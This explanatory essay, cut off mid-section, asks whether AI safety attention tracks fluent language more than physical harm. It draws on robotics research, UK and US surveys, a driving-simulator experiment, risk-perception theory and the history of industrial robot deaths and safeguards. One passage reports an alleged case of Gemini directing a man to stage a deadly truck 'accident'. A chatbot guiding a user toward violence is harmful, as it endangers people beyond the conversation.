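# Does AI safety attention follow fluent language rather than the power to cause physical harm?

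## The claim and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) includes such different machines as chatbots, driverless taxis, welding robots and programs that trade shares. All of them can do harm, and all receive some safety attention, which here means concern and debate about possible harms, legal duties, and money and staff to work on them. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the debate has been about language models, which run such chatbots and are trained to predict and generate text. Some engineers, lawyers and policy researchers think the balance is wrong. They point out that a chatbot produces words, while a car or a robot arm can kill someone directly. This view easily leads to the suspicion that people pay attention to some machines because they talk, and overlook others because they don't.

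### Three claims in one

That suspicion contains three claims. The *fluency claim* is that safety attention rises with linguistic fluency, the ability to produce natural, relevant speech or text, regardless of how much the system understands. The *disproportion claim* is that talking systems get more attention than their power to do harm justifies. The *neglect claim* is that non-verbal agentic systems get too little oversight as a result. A non-verbal system produces movements, trades, targets or designs instead of language. An agentic system pursues a goal through a series of actions, with little human direction between steps.

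The claims about fluency, disproportion and neglect can be true or false separately. Attention could rise with fluency and still be proportionate, if the most fluent systems were also the most capable and dangerous. Chatbots could get more attention than they warrant for a reason other than fluency, such as their number of users, if a product that didn't use language but had as many users would have been treated the same way. Regulators might also overlook warehouse robots even if chatbots got exactly the scrutiny they deserved.

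Strictly, that last case covers only half of the neglect claim. "As a result" implies both that fluency attracts some attention and that attention is scarce, so that an hour spent on chatbots is an hour not spent on robots. This trade-off is more plausible in some settings than others. A factory inspector probably does not inspect fewer robots because a parliament is holding hearings on chatbots, but a doctoral student choosing a thesis topic cannot easily pick both.

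### Who has argued what

Robotics researchers often say that AI safety work neglects physical harm. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call for layered safeguards that take account of a robot's surroundings, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. Penn Engineering's account of that paper, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), says that efforts at alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values) have "almost entirely focused on chatbots". *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) says that the field of AI safety "predominantly focuses on digital harms". In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call the risks of AI with a physical body "critically understudied".

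The Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit founded in mid-2026, reports in its launch paper, *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, that companies have raised more than $18.7 billion for general-purpose robot models. It adds that, to the best of its knowledge, dedicated funding for the safety of those models "rounds to zero". The institute was asking for donations at the time.

Some evidence counts against the claim. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, draws on more than 500 works, although many come from neighbouring fields and the survey describes embodied AI safety as "in its infancy". The Physical AI Safety Institute acknowledges that engineers have studied robot safety for decades, but almost always for machines with one narrow task, where safety has a clear meaning, such as not hitting a person who walks into the work area. The believable claim of neglect is therefore fairly narrow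 and concerns general-purpose robots controlled by large models. Companies began to fund these robots on a large scale only after late 2023, so some of the gap in safety attention may be ordinary delay.

None of these writers names speech as the cause. The institute blames an assumption within the field that dangerous AI will look like today's language models. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched a robot safety laboratory in 2026, point to the tools. They say most methods for aligning, inspecting and testing AI rely on language inputs and outputs, and few people know how to check a stream of motor commands. Language plays a different part in this explanation than in the popular complaint. Researchers would favour text because it is easy to read and test, whether or not fluent machines impressed them.

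Amos Toh, a lawyer then at Human Rights Watch, made a similar complaint about software that has no physical body. Toh (2024) argued in *The Algorithms Too Few People Are Talking About* that a preoccupation with generative AI (systems that produce text or images) was overshadowing the algorithms that governments use to calculate benefits and flag fraud. One of his examples partly weakens his argument. In the Netherlands, tax authorities relying on a flawed algorithm wrongly accused as many as 26,000 parents of benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The algorithm had no body and didn't converse with anyone, yet it drew a great deal of political attention, although only after the harm was done.

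Others have linked fluent language to attention, but for different purposes. In an interview reported by TechSpot in 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that people wrongly take skill with language for intelligence. In a separate interview with TIME that year, he rejected calls to regulate language models as dangerous. Together, the two remarks come close to arguing that fluent language causes public fear of AI. But that argument depends on the models being weak (LeCun rated them below a house cat), and their progress since 2024 has undercut that premise. LeCun also wasn't arguing that robots get too little attention.

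Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that the "agent-like interfaces" of large models encourage people to debate them as if they were minds, and that this distracts from real problems, namely the models' cultural and economic effects. They also offer the rapid improvement of language models as a competing explanation for the focus on them. A forum post, *The real AI safety risk is a conceptual exploit*, extends the argument furthest into policy. It lists "regulatory misdirection" among the consequences of mistaking coherent language for a mind, meaning rules that treat the AI as a party with interests and leave out the companies deploying it.

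Each half of the causal chain has defenders, but no prominent author seems to have argued for the whole chain, from fluent speech to under-supervised machines. That does not make the claim false, but it means that complaints about neglected robots, even well-founded ones, are not evidence that fluent speech caused the neglect.

### What counts as attention

Four different things go by the name of safety attention, and each leaves its own kind of record:

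- Public concern is what people say they worry about, in surveys and experiments.
- News and political debate consists of articles, speeches, hearings and summits.
- Binding duties are obligations in law that an authority can enforce, as opposed to a voluntary standard or a company's promise.
- Money and staff means research grants, agency budgets and the number of people who work on a problem.

These can point in opposite directions for a single technology. In July 2023 Missy Cummings, an engineer who had recently advised the US highway safety agency, complained in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the regulation of AI in vehicles "isn't happening yet". Within months, California had withdrawn Cruise's authority to run driverless taxis in San Francisco, and Tesla had agreed to recall cars with its Autopilot driver-assistance system, as Steven Shladover recounts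 in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*. Cummings wanted rules that set limits on such software before it reached the road. Few such rules existed, but agencies could already stop a service or force a repair, and these powers impose binding duties on companies even if hardly anyone was debating them.

A law can also impose duties based on whether a system can converse. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*, definitions in the US chatbot bills of 2026 differ in scope, and one based on conversational capability may cover tutoring tools and general assistants as well as artificial companions. Such a definition supports the fluency claim only where the harm at issue comes from something other than conversation. If the harm comes from conversation itself, as when a person grows dependent on a companion chatbot, it is sensible for the bill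 to define its scope that way.

### What counts as harm

Direct harm is harm that a system does by its own movement. It requires actuation, which turns a computed decision into physical movement or force through motors, brakes, valves or weapons. Indirect harm passes through a person or another computer system that acts on the system's output. Alt and colleagues similarly define physical AI as AI that acts directly in the physical world, excluding systems that act through human intermediaries.

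For direct harm, the physics gives an obvious first measure. A moving body carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed. A 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, carries

½ × 2,000 × 13.9² ≈ 193,000 joules, or 193 kJ,

about what it would have after falling ten metres. A 100 kg robot link moving at 2 metres per second carries ½ × 100 × 2² = 200 joules, comparable to a 10 kg weight dropped from two metres. That is enough to injure someone badly, but it is nearly a thousand times less than the car. A chatbot's reply carries almost nothing. If attention ought to follow kinetic energy, cars should get nearly all of it, robot arms a sliver, and chatbots none.

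Few people would accept that conclusion, and rightly so. Text can be computer code that, when run, opens a valve or shuts down a hospital's records, releasing energy or causing damage that was never in the text. Text can also be advice that a person acts on. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a pending lawsuit in which Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. The truck never arrived and he went home. The institute uses the case to show that an AI without a body still has to persuade a human, which is a real obstacle, but the case also shows that little would have had to change for the plan to go ahead.

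Kinetic energy is a poor measure of potential harm, even for machines with bodies. A stalled driverless car has none, yet IEEE Spectrum describes such cars blocking streets and keeping out emergency crews. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, which requires little movement. Toh reports that an algorithm in Arkansas cut home care hours for older and disabled people so sharply that some went without meals and baths. Kinetic energy puts a rough limit on the damage one collision can do, but not on indirect harm.

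Counting actual injuries is better, but one difficulty is accounting for exposure, meaning how much people use a system, whether in miles, robot-years or users. Cummings put the deaths linked to automotive AI in the United States at 25 or more by mid-2023, but that number means little without the distance driven. Small fleets are also hard to judge because they have so little exposure. According to figures in Scientific American, US drivers have about one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours of driving. A driverless fleet with the same rate would average 0.28 fatal crashes per million hours, so it would have about a three in four chance of having none in that time.

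The other difficulty is that injuries already on record may be the wrong thing to count. Someone who thinks a future language model could help to kill a million people will disagree about the disproportion claim with someone who counts only deaths so far, however good the statistics become. Harm from robots is also easier to record than harm from chatbots, because investigators can usually establish that a robot struck a worker but may never learn how much a chatbot's advice influenced someone's decision.

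### Rival explanations and their predictions

Most versions of the claim compare chatbots, which talk but have no body, with robots, which have bodies but typically don't talk. Other systems can help separate the effect of speech from the effect of having a body. Trading algorithms and benefit-scoring software neither talk nor move, so if systems get less attention because they don't talk, these should get as little as robots do. A robot controlled by a language model both talks and moves. If speech attracts attention, adding the language model should raise concern about the robot by more than the added danger warrants.

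The claim is hard to test because AI became fluent in the same few years as several other changes that might explain the attention equally well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses how readily people ascribe human qualities to fluent machines. This tendency makes the claim plausible but doesn't show that fluency matters more than the alternatives.

Generality is probably the strongest rival explanation. A system that can attempt almost any task can fail in ways nobody anticipated, which is a reason to worry whether or not it speaks. The number of users is another possible explanation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users by late 2025, according to *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), and a small risk per user adds up at that scale. Fluency may have helped attract those users, in which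 case it would have drawn attention indirectly, without any illusion that the systems have minds.

If attention follows novelty, legislators should debate whatever has no rules yet. Cars, factory machines and stock exchanges had regulators long before they had AI, but language models had no regulator of their own. Language models should therefore get the debate, while the older systems have the binding duties. If attention follows fear of rare catastrophes, it should go to anything that experts connect with mass death, including weapons that don't produce language.

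Visible accidents have only sometimes led governments to act. Cummings writes that neither her plea to a Senate committee in 2016 nor the death of Joshua Brown weeks later, in a Tesla with Autopilot running, moved the government to act. California did act against Cruise in 2023, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian and the company failed to report the event fully and on time. Accidents may lead to change only where an agency has the power to revoke a permit.

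The table adds another explanation, ease of study, which Alt and colleagues' account suggests. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the main one could differ for each kind of attention.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Talking systems draw attention even when they are narrow or have few users | Silent systems of similar reach and danger draw just as much |
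| Generality | Systems that can do many tasks draw attention, talking or silent | General-purpose robots draw no more than single-task ones |
| Number of users | Attention jumps when a product reaches the mass public | Strong concern about a model that the public cannot yet use |
| Novelty | New systems get debate; older machines get binding duties | A long-regulated machine stirs as much debate as a new one |
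| Fear of rare catastrophes | Attention follows the worst plausible outcome, including for silent weapons | Laws concentrate on everyday chatbots and pass over the most dangerous systems |
| Visible accidents | Attention rises after harm to identifiable victims | Deaths that change nothing, or strict rules with no accident before them |
| Ease of study | Research money and staff go to text; public concern and law need not follow | Researchers move to robots while testing them is still expensive |

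## How people judge machines that talk: experiments and surveys

The fluency explanation requires that fluent language make a machine seem to have a mind, and that people worry more about machines that seem to have one. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for the first claim but much less for the second, and in one well-known experiment a car's voice made people calmer.

### Why fluent language suggests a mind

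People treated language as evidence of thought long before computers existed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts that René Descartes considered the apt use of words across endlessly varied situations the only reliable outward sign of thought. Alan Turing gave conversation a similar role in 1950, when he proposed that an interrogator exchange text with a computer and a human and try to tell them apart. For most of history, people could safely infer a mind from speech, because only people could hold a conversation. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that this inference became a mental shortcut, which people now apply to language models.

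Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA played a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what users typed and returning scripted replies, yet users credited it with understanding and empathy. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that this impression fades quickly with ELIZA but survives long exchanges with a language model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the name "linguistic pareidolia" for the effect, after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and warns that it may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer.

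Technical training doesn't always stop people from seeing a mind in a language model. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. Few if any experts agreed, and Google ended his employment. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Lemoine tried to protect LaMDA, even seeking legal representation for its interests.

Lemoine's belief is less unusual among the public. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a survey in which most US participants credited language models with at least some conscious experience, and participants more familiar with AI did so more. "Some" may be a weak claim, though. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a 2025 study, participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly conscious). Someone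 who answers 10 on such a scale credits the chatbot with some experience but mostly doubts that it is conscious.

Fluency may not be the main cue people use to judge whether a machine is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a model's apparent knowledge mattered less than whether it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion. The same cue made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less. Companies can partly control these cues. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) identified 17 human-like behaviours in ChatGPT's replies, including empathy and talk about itself, but direct questions about its inner states often produced a disclaimer. Two equally fluent chatbots could therefore differ considerably in how much they seem to have minds.

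Movement can suggest a mind too. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a silent animation of triangles and circles. Viewers described a social scene, with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Later experiments found that simple patterns of motion are enough to make a shape appear to have goals. Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, offers an evolutionary explanation: mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than failing to notice a real one. If Barrett is right, people should be at least as alert to things that move, such as driverless cars and robot arms, as to things that talk.

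Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of mental capacity that people attribute to things. Agency is the capacity to plan and exercise self-control, and experience is the capacity to feel pain, pleasure or hunger. A machine's capacity to suffer would be a reason for sympathy, while its capacity to plan might be a reason for caution. Surveys about whether chatbots are conscious mostly measure whether people attribute experience to them, so they provide little evidence of whether anyone finds chatbots dangerous.

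### What a voice changes

Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, separated the effect of a voice from the effect of the words. Across four experiments, participants either heard a person's thoughts spoken aloud or read the same thoughts as text, then judged whether a human or a computer had produced them. Those who heard a voice were more likely to say a human. Watching a silent, subtitled video of the speaker did not make participants more likely to say a human than reading the text alone. In the last experiment, Schroeder and Epley removed the voice's natural variation in pace and intonation, and the effect of hearing it disappeared.

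The words were the same in both versions, so their fluency can't explain the difference. The difference came from hearing a speaker who seemed to be thinking and feeling while talking. This fits poorly with the claim that attention follows fluent language, since the chatbots that started the debate after 2022 communicated mostly in writing. But the experiments predate those chatbots, and people's guesses about who or what writes fluent text may have changed since.

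*The Mind in the Machine* (2014) comes closer to the question of danger. Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator and randomly assigned each to one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car that participants drove themselves. The second could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third drove the same way but had a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice that delivered much the same script.

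Participants drove a course for about six minutes and then rated how smart the car was, how well it could sense and anticipate events, and how much they trusted it. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. Waytz and colleagues had designed the crash to be virtually unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. They recorded the change in each participant's heart rate and had 42 students rate how startled the participants looked on video. The researchers counted a calmer reaction as a sign of trust.

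The table gives the differences between the cars in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Effect of the car driving itself | Further effect of name, gender and voice |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | +1.44 | +0.65 |
| Overall trust | +0.93 | +0.48 |
| Trust that participants reported | +0.98 | No significant difference |
| Trust inferred from calmness in the crash | No significant difference | +0.68 |
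| Blame placed on the car and its makers | +1.29 | −0.44 |

People thought Iris, a self-driving car with a name, gender and voice, had more of a mind than the silent self-driving car. They also stayed calmer and blamed Iris less when it crashed. They did not report significantly more trust in Iris, so the evidence for extra trust is mainly physical. That evidence is rough, because heart rate and startle ratings were only weakly correlated (0.28). The experiment was also small, with about 33 people per car, and it can't isolate the effect of the voice because the name, gender and voice always came together.

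Silent self-driving (the middle column) raised perceived mind by more than twice as much as the name, gender and voice did. Some of that increase is accurate, because a car that steers itself does sense its surroundings better than one that doesn't. But, consistent with Heider and Simmel's result, people did not need speech to see something like a mind in a machine.

If the result holds more widely, speech can make a machine seem to have more of a mind and to be less dangerous. People who find a talking machine competent have less reason to demand that someone check it, and they would worry more about a silent one. The fluency claim predicts the opposite, that the public would worry more about the talking machine.

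Waytz and colleagues' own theory suggests that this result may not apply to every machine. They argue that a machine that appears to have a mind seems better at whatever job it has. A self-driving car that can think should therefore seem safer, while a "warbot" that can think should seem more lethal and sinister, though they did not test the warbot. If they are right, speech might make people less afraid of machines meant to help them but more afraid of machines meant to kill. General-purpose chatbots are hard to place in this scheme because their job depends on what the user asks. Someone can also trust a chatbot's recipe advice and still fear what chatbots will do to schools or jobs, which an experiment on drivers can't detect.

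### Which uses of AI worry people

Surveys can test the prediction more directly if the same people answer questions about several systems. The most useful one is *How do people feel about AI?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute carried out with The Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, 3,513 UK residents answered questions about eight uses of AI. They came from a panel recruited at random, and 62% of those invited took part. The table shows six of the eight uses.

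| Use of AI | Talks? | Has a body? | Concerned | Think it beneficial | Had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | No | Yes | 75% | 45% | 93% |
| Mental health chatbots | Yes | No | 63% | 36% | 25% |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | No | No | 59% | 47% | 18% |
| Robotic care assistants | Not mainly | Yes | 58% | 55% | 24% |
| General-purpose language models | Yes | No | 47% | 63% | 61% |
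| Facial recognition in policing | No | No | 39% | 91% | 90% |

Of the six systems, people worry most about one that moves and doesn't talk. Concern averages 55% for the two talking systems and 58% for the other four, a negligible difference. Both talking systems converse fluently and may run on the same kind of model, but concern is 16 percentage points higher for the chatbot that offers mental health support. The system's expected use seems to matter a good deal more to people than how well it talks.

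Respondents also picked their concerns from a list, and relatively few of the popular ones involved physical danger. For driverless cars, the top concerns were unreliability (69%) and not knowing who is accountable for a mistake (66%). For care robots, 82% worried that patients would lose human contact, and 59% that the robot would be unsafe. The leading worry about general-purpose language models was that people would lose the ability to think problems through (66%), followed by biased content (50%) and harmful content (47%). One concern was about fluency itself, as 63% worried that users of mental health chatbots might not realise they weren't talking to a human. These respondents worried that fluent speech could deceive someone, which is different from being deceived by it themselves.

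An earlier wave of the survey covered more machines. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain in November and December 2022. Driverless cars worried 72% of those asked about them, and autonomous weapons worried 71%. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, and the one-point gap is effectively a tie. ChatGPT came out two weeks after the fieldwork began, so the public was already worried about these machines before most people had used a fluent chatbot.

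That wave asked about 17 uses, and more than half of respondents were concerned about six of them: driverless cars, autonomous weapons, two kinds of targeted advertising, software that screens job applicants, and virtual healthcare assistants. Only the healthcare assistants converse. Perceived benefits outweighed concern for both smart speakers, which talk, and robotic vacuum cleaners, which move, so neither speech nor movement is enough to alarm people when the machine does a household task.

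Concern rose between the two waves, although the published accounts disagree about driverless cars. The Ada Lovelace Institute says concern increased for every use that both waves covered. NatCen, which ran the second survey, says in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that concern increased for all of them except driverless cars. The recorded change for cars is three points, and the first wave left out Northern Ireland, so it is safest to treat concern about cars as high and roughly steady.

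Concern about welfare software rose far more, from 44% to 59%, even though only 18% of people had heard of it in 2024. Most of the people who were concerned can't have been reacting to anything they knew about the software. ChatGPT and the coverage of it may have made people uneasy about AI in general, including systems that don't talk. If so, fluent machines increased public concern about these other systems, which is the opposite of what the neglect claim predicts. The surveys can't establish this, because benefit-scoring scandals or a general loss of trust in government would produce the same numbers.

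### Fear of driverless cars

American polls go back further but cover only cars. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who said yes fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% in a survey that Fortune reported in January 2018. It rose to 71% in the survey after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona (*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*), and AAA blamed the rise on well-publicised crashes. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* gives 55% for 2022, 68% for 2023 and 66% for 2024. In 2025 about six in ten were afraid, and only 13% said they would trust such a car (CollisionWeek, *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, 2025).

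In each of these surveys, most drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, even though they had never had a conversation with one. The rise in fear after the Tempe crash fits the explanation that people react to visible accidents. The 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is harder to interpret, because driverless cars received bad publicity and ChatGPT was released in the same period.

Polls from 2026 find the same wariness, with signs that it is easing in places. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November, found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were also uncomfortable, though they tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human drivers. In Los Angeles County, where robotaxis already carry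 passengers, most of the 1,280 residents in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) doubted the cars' safety, and only 5% had recently used one. Americans as a whole may be becoming more open to robotaxis, according to *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026).

Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons' greatest fear about self-driving cars is the loss of jobs. High concern about a machine that can kill people therefore doesn't always reflect a fear of being killed.

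AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that, among US drivers with at least some knowledge of vehicle automation, comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose over those years, while comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars fell. Trains and cars can both kill, and neither converses, so speech and physical force alone cannot explain public concern.

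### Dread, unfamiliarity and speech

The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on a long list of qualities. Most of the ratings reduced to two dimensions, which Slovic described in *Perception of Risk* (1987). A hazard scores high on *dread* if people feel they can't control it and think it could kill them, or kill many at once, and if its risks fall on people who don't get the benefits. It scores high on *unfamiliarity* (Slovic's term was "unknown risk") if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread mattered most among lay people, who judged hazards that scored higher on it to be riskier and wanted government to regulate them more strictly. Experts' judgements of risk stayed closer to the number of deaths per year.

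Dread explains the top of the British rankings well. Autonomous weapons are designed to kill, and a passenger in a driverless car has handed control of a potentially lethal machine to software. Dread also explains why robotic vacuum cleaners cause little concern. It explains the middle of the rankings less well, since mental health chatbots worry slightly more people than robots that physically handle patients. And if dread of mass death drove public concern about AI, general-purpose language models should rank higher than they do, because many researchers had warned by 2024 that such systems could lead to catastrophe. Those warnings had either not reached the British public or not persuaded it.

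The surveys didn't ask about unfamiliarity in Slovic's sense, but the share of people who had heard of each use is a rough substitute. Among five of the six uses in the table, the three that few people had heard of worry more people than the two that are well known. The sixth, driverless cars, is an exception because it is both the best known and the most worrying. Software that assesses loan applicants doesn't fit the pattern either. Only 24% of people had heard of it, yet its perceived benefits outweighed concern.

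Familiarity can also be measured by experience rather than awareness. Nearly everyone in Britain knows that driverless cars exist, but few have ridden in one, whereas 40% had already used a language model. By that measure, driverless cars would count as unfamiliar and the rankings would fit Slovic's account better. Automated trains fit too, since they have run in some cities for decades. In the 2022 survey, people who had heard of care robots, healthcare chatbots or autonomous weapons viewed them more favourably than people who hadn't. This suggests that familiarity can reassure people, although the opposite was true for targeted advertising.

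Perceived benefit predicts how much each use worries people better than dread, unfamiliarity or speech does. From most to least beneficial in people's view, the six uses in the table are facial recognition, language models, care robots, welfare software, driverless cars and mental health chatbots. The order from least to most worrying is the same, except that the last two change places. Slovic and his colleagues later found the same inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit for other hazards. They argued that people consult a general feeling of liking or disliking, then judge both risk and benefit to match it. The table covers only six uses in one country, and worry may lower perceived benefit as easily as perceived benefit lowers worry. Still, perceived benefit would account for the popularity of general-purpose chatbots among uses of AI, since people find them useful, in large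 part because they are fluent.

In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) conclude from 251 studies published since 2011 that attitudes depend heavily on where AI is used. People tend to support it where it seems to extend human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it where it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. Worry about driverless cars, care robots and therapy chatbots fits this pattern, since all three replace a person. Police facial recognition fits less well, because it is a surveillance technology but worried the fewest people in the British table, though 57% of Black respondents were worried.

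### Concern is not a demand for rules

None of these surveys shows how much regulation people want for each machine. In the 2024 British survey, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. NatCen's summary describes them as the 72% who "support laws regulating AI use", which is a slightly different claim. More importantly, the question was about AI in general, so someone who worries about driverless cars but not chatbots may have been thinking of either or both.

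People's concern about a machine also does not always match their support for rules. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies that run them. Someone may want strict rules for a machine because they would like to use it, while someone else may fear driverless cars and avoid them without wanting the government to act.

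The form of the questions also limits what the surveys can show. AAA asks drivers whether they would be afraid to *ride* in a self-driving car, which has no equivalent for a chatbot, so its figures can't be compared with concern about language models. The British surveys do allow a comparison, but they prompt respondents for an opinion on each use. Most of the 59% who said that welfare software concerned them would not have thought of it otherwise. Because these surveys give every machine equal space, they can show how people judge each one when asked, but not which machines they talk about at home, write to their representatives about or read about in the news.

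## Industrial robots: from the first deaths to today's standards

Factory robots have a record of deaths, lawsuits, technical standards and injury claims going back to the 1970s, which is a different kind of evidence from surveys. Most are mechanical arms, bolted to the floor, that repeat programmed movements. They don't talk, and most have little that anyone would call intelligence, but they can crush a person. If people overlook machines that don't talk, factory robots should be among the clearest examples.

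### The first deaths

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, died in January 1979 inside an automated storage system, where one-ton carts with mechanical arms moved castings on and off the shelves. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he went to the third level to investigate a malfunction, and a cart struck him from behind and crushed him. Colleagues found his body about half an hour later.

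Williams's family sued Litton, which had built the system. They argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury awarded $10 million in 1983, and Litton later settled for less. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had failed to train Williams and had let him in without locking out the machinery. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), partly because workers' compensation law shields employers from damages claims over injuries at work.

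In July 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, climbed over a safety barrier to check a faulty robot. Opening the barrier would have cut the robot's power. He apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against another machine. His colleagues didn't know how to operate the robot and failed to stop it. Officials made the death public that December. Their investigation found that workers knew too little about the robots, and the plant put man-high fences around its other two robots.

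The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) reported a later Michigan death as the country's first documented robot-related fatality. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) describes a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience, whose robot took castings from one machine, dipped them in a tank and put them into a press. In July 1984 he went within the robot's reach while it was running, perhaps to clear away scrap metal with an air hose. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole that the company had installed to restrain stray arm movements. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest.

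CDC's workplace safety institute, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), sent a team to the plant. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, a colleague came to look only after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Workers could not free the operator with the first handheld controller they tried, and he died five days later.

CDC claimed to have documented the first US case, but Williams had died five years earlier and newspapers had covered the $10 million verdict. NIOSH may have missed his death or not counted a storage cart as a robot. Either way, the national record of robot deaths was unreliable from the start.

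Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, compared the 1984 death with four in Japan, one of which closely resembles Urada's. All five victims were experienced, had gone in to fix something, and had bypassed a safety measure, deliberately or by accident. In each case the robot hit the worker from behind and pushed him against other equipment.

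NIOSH suggested that the Michigan operator's behaviour may have been the main cause. He had completed a week's training three weeks earlier, and colleagues had warned him to stay out while the robot was running. But the safety rail had gaps of 19 and 32 inches (48 and 81 cm), wide enough to walk through. CDC cited surveys in which unauthorised entry accounted for only 11% of robot injuries in Japan and 5% in Sweden. The largest share occurred while people were programming or repairing robots, work that often had to be done up close, so telling those workers to keep away couldn't protect them.

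The investigators recommended a fence around the whole work station, with gates that stop the robot. They wanted safety poles eliminated because a robot can trap someone against them. They also recommended control panels outside the robot's reach, slow speeds during programming, regular retraining, and discipline for anyone who entered without first cutting the power. That December, NIOSH issued a national alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984).

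Sanderson and colleagues also noted that the operator had nicknamed his robot "Robby". They speculated that workers who think of a robot as a teammate may pay less attention to its dangers. This is only an anecdote, but it recalls the calmer drivers in Waytz and colleagues' simulator. Unlike their car, though, Robby had no voice.

### How a robot cell protects people

A robot cell is a robot's work area, together with its fences and controls. To design a safe one, engineers first list everything that people will do there, because even a robot that replaces a welder needs people to set it up, clear its jams and repair it. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, by Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, identified eight kinds of manual work around robots, from installation and programming to troubleshooting and maintenance, and then worked backwards from possible accidents to their causes.

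During normal production, the main protection is keeping people away from the robot. A fence surrounds everything the arm can reach, including the space behind it, and leaves enough room that the arm can't trap anyone against a post or wall. Each gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. A worker has to press a reset button outside the fence, where they can see the cell clearly. Where parts pass in and out, a pressure-sensitive mat or a light curtain (a row of beams that a person's body interrupts) can replace the gate.

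Repairs require a stricter procedure called lockout. Workers shut the robot down, disconnect its electricity and any hydraulic or air pressure, and padlock the switches so nobody else can restore the power. They release any stored energy, for instance by lowering a raised arm, then try to start the robot to confirm it can't move. Lockout would probably have prevented one of the Japanese deaths, in which a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach.

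Programmers can't always cut the power, because they may need to see the robot move. While they work this way, the robot's speed is usually limited to 250 millimetres per second, and it moves only while the programmer holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder in panic stops the robot. Slowing a 100 kg robot link from 2 metres per second to 0.25 cuts its kinetic energy from 200 joules to about 3.

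Some newer cells have no fence. With speed-and-separation monitoring, scanners or cameras measure the distance between the robot and nearby people. The robot slows as someone approaches and stops before they can touch it. The minimum distance has to cover how far both can move before the robot comes to rest:

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + safety margin

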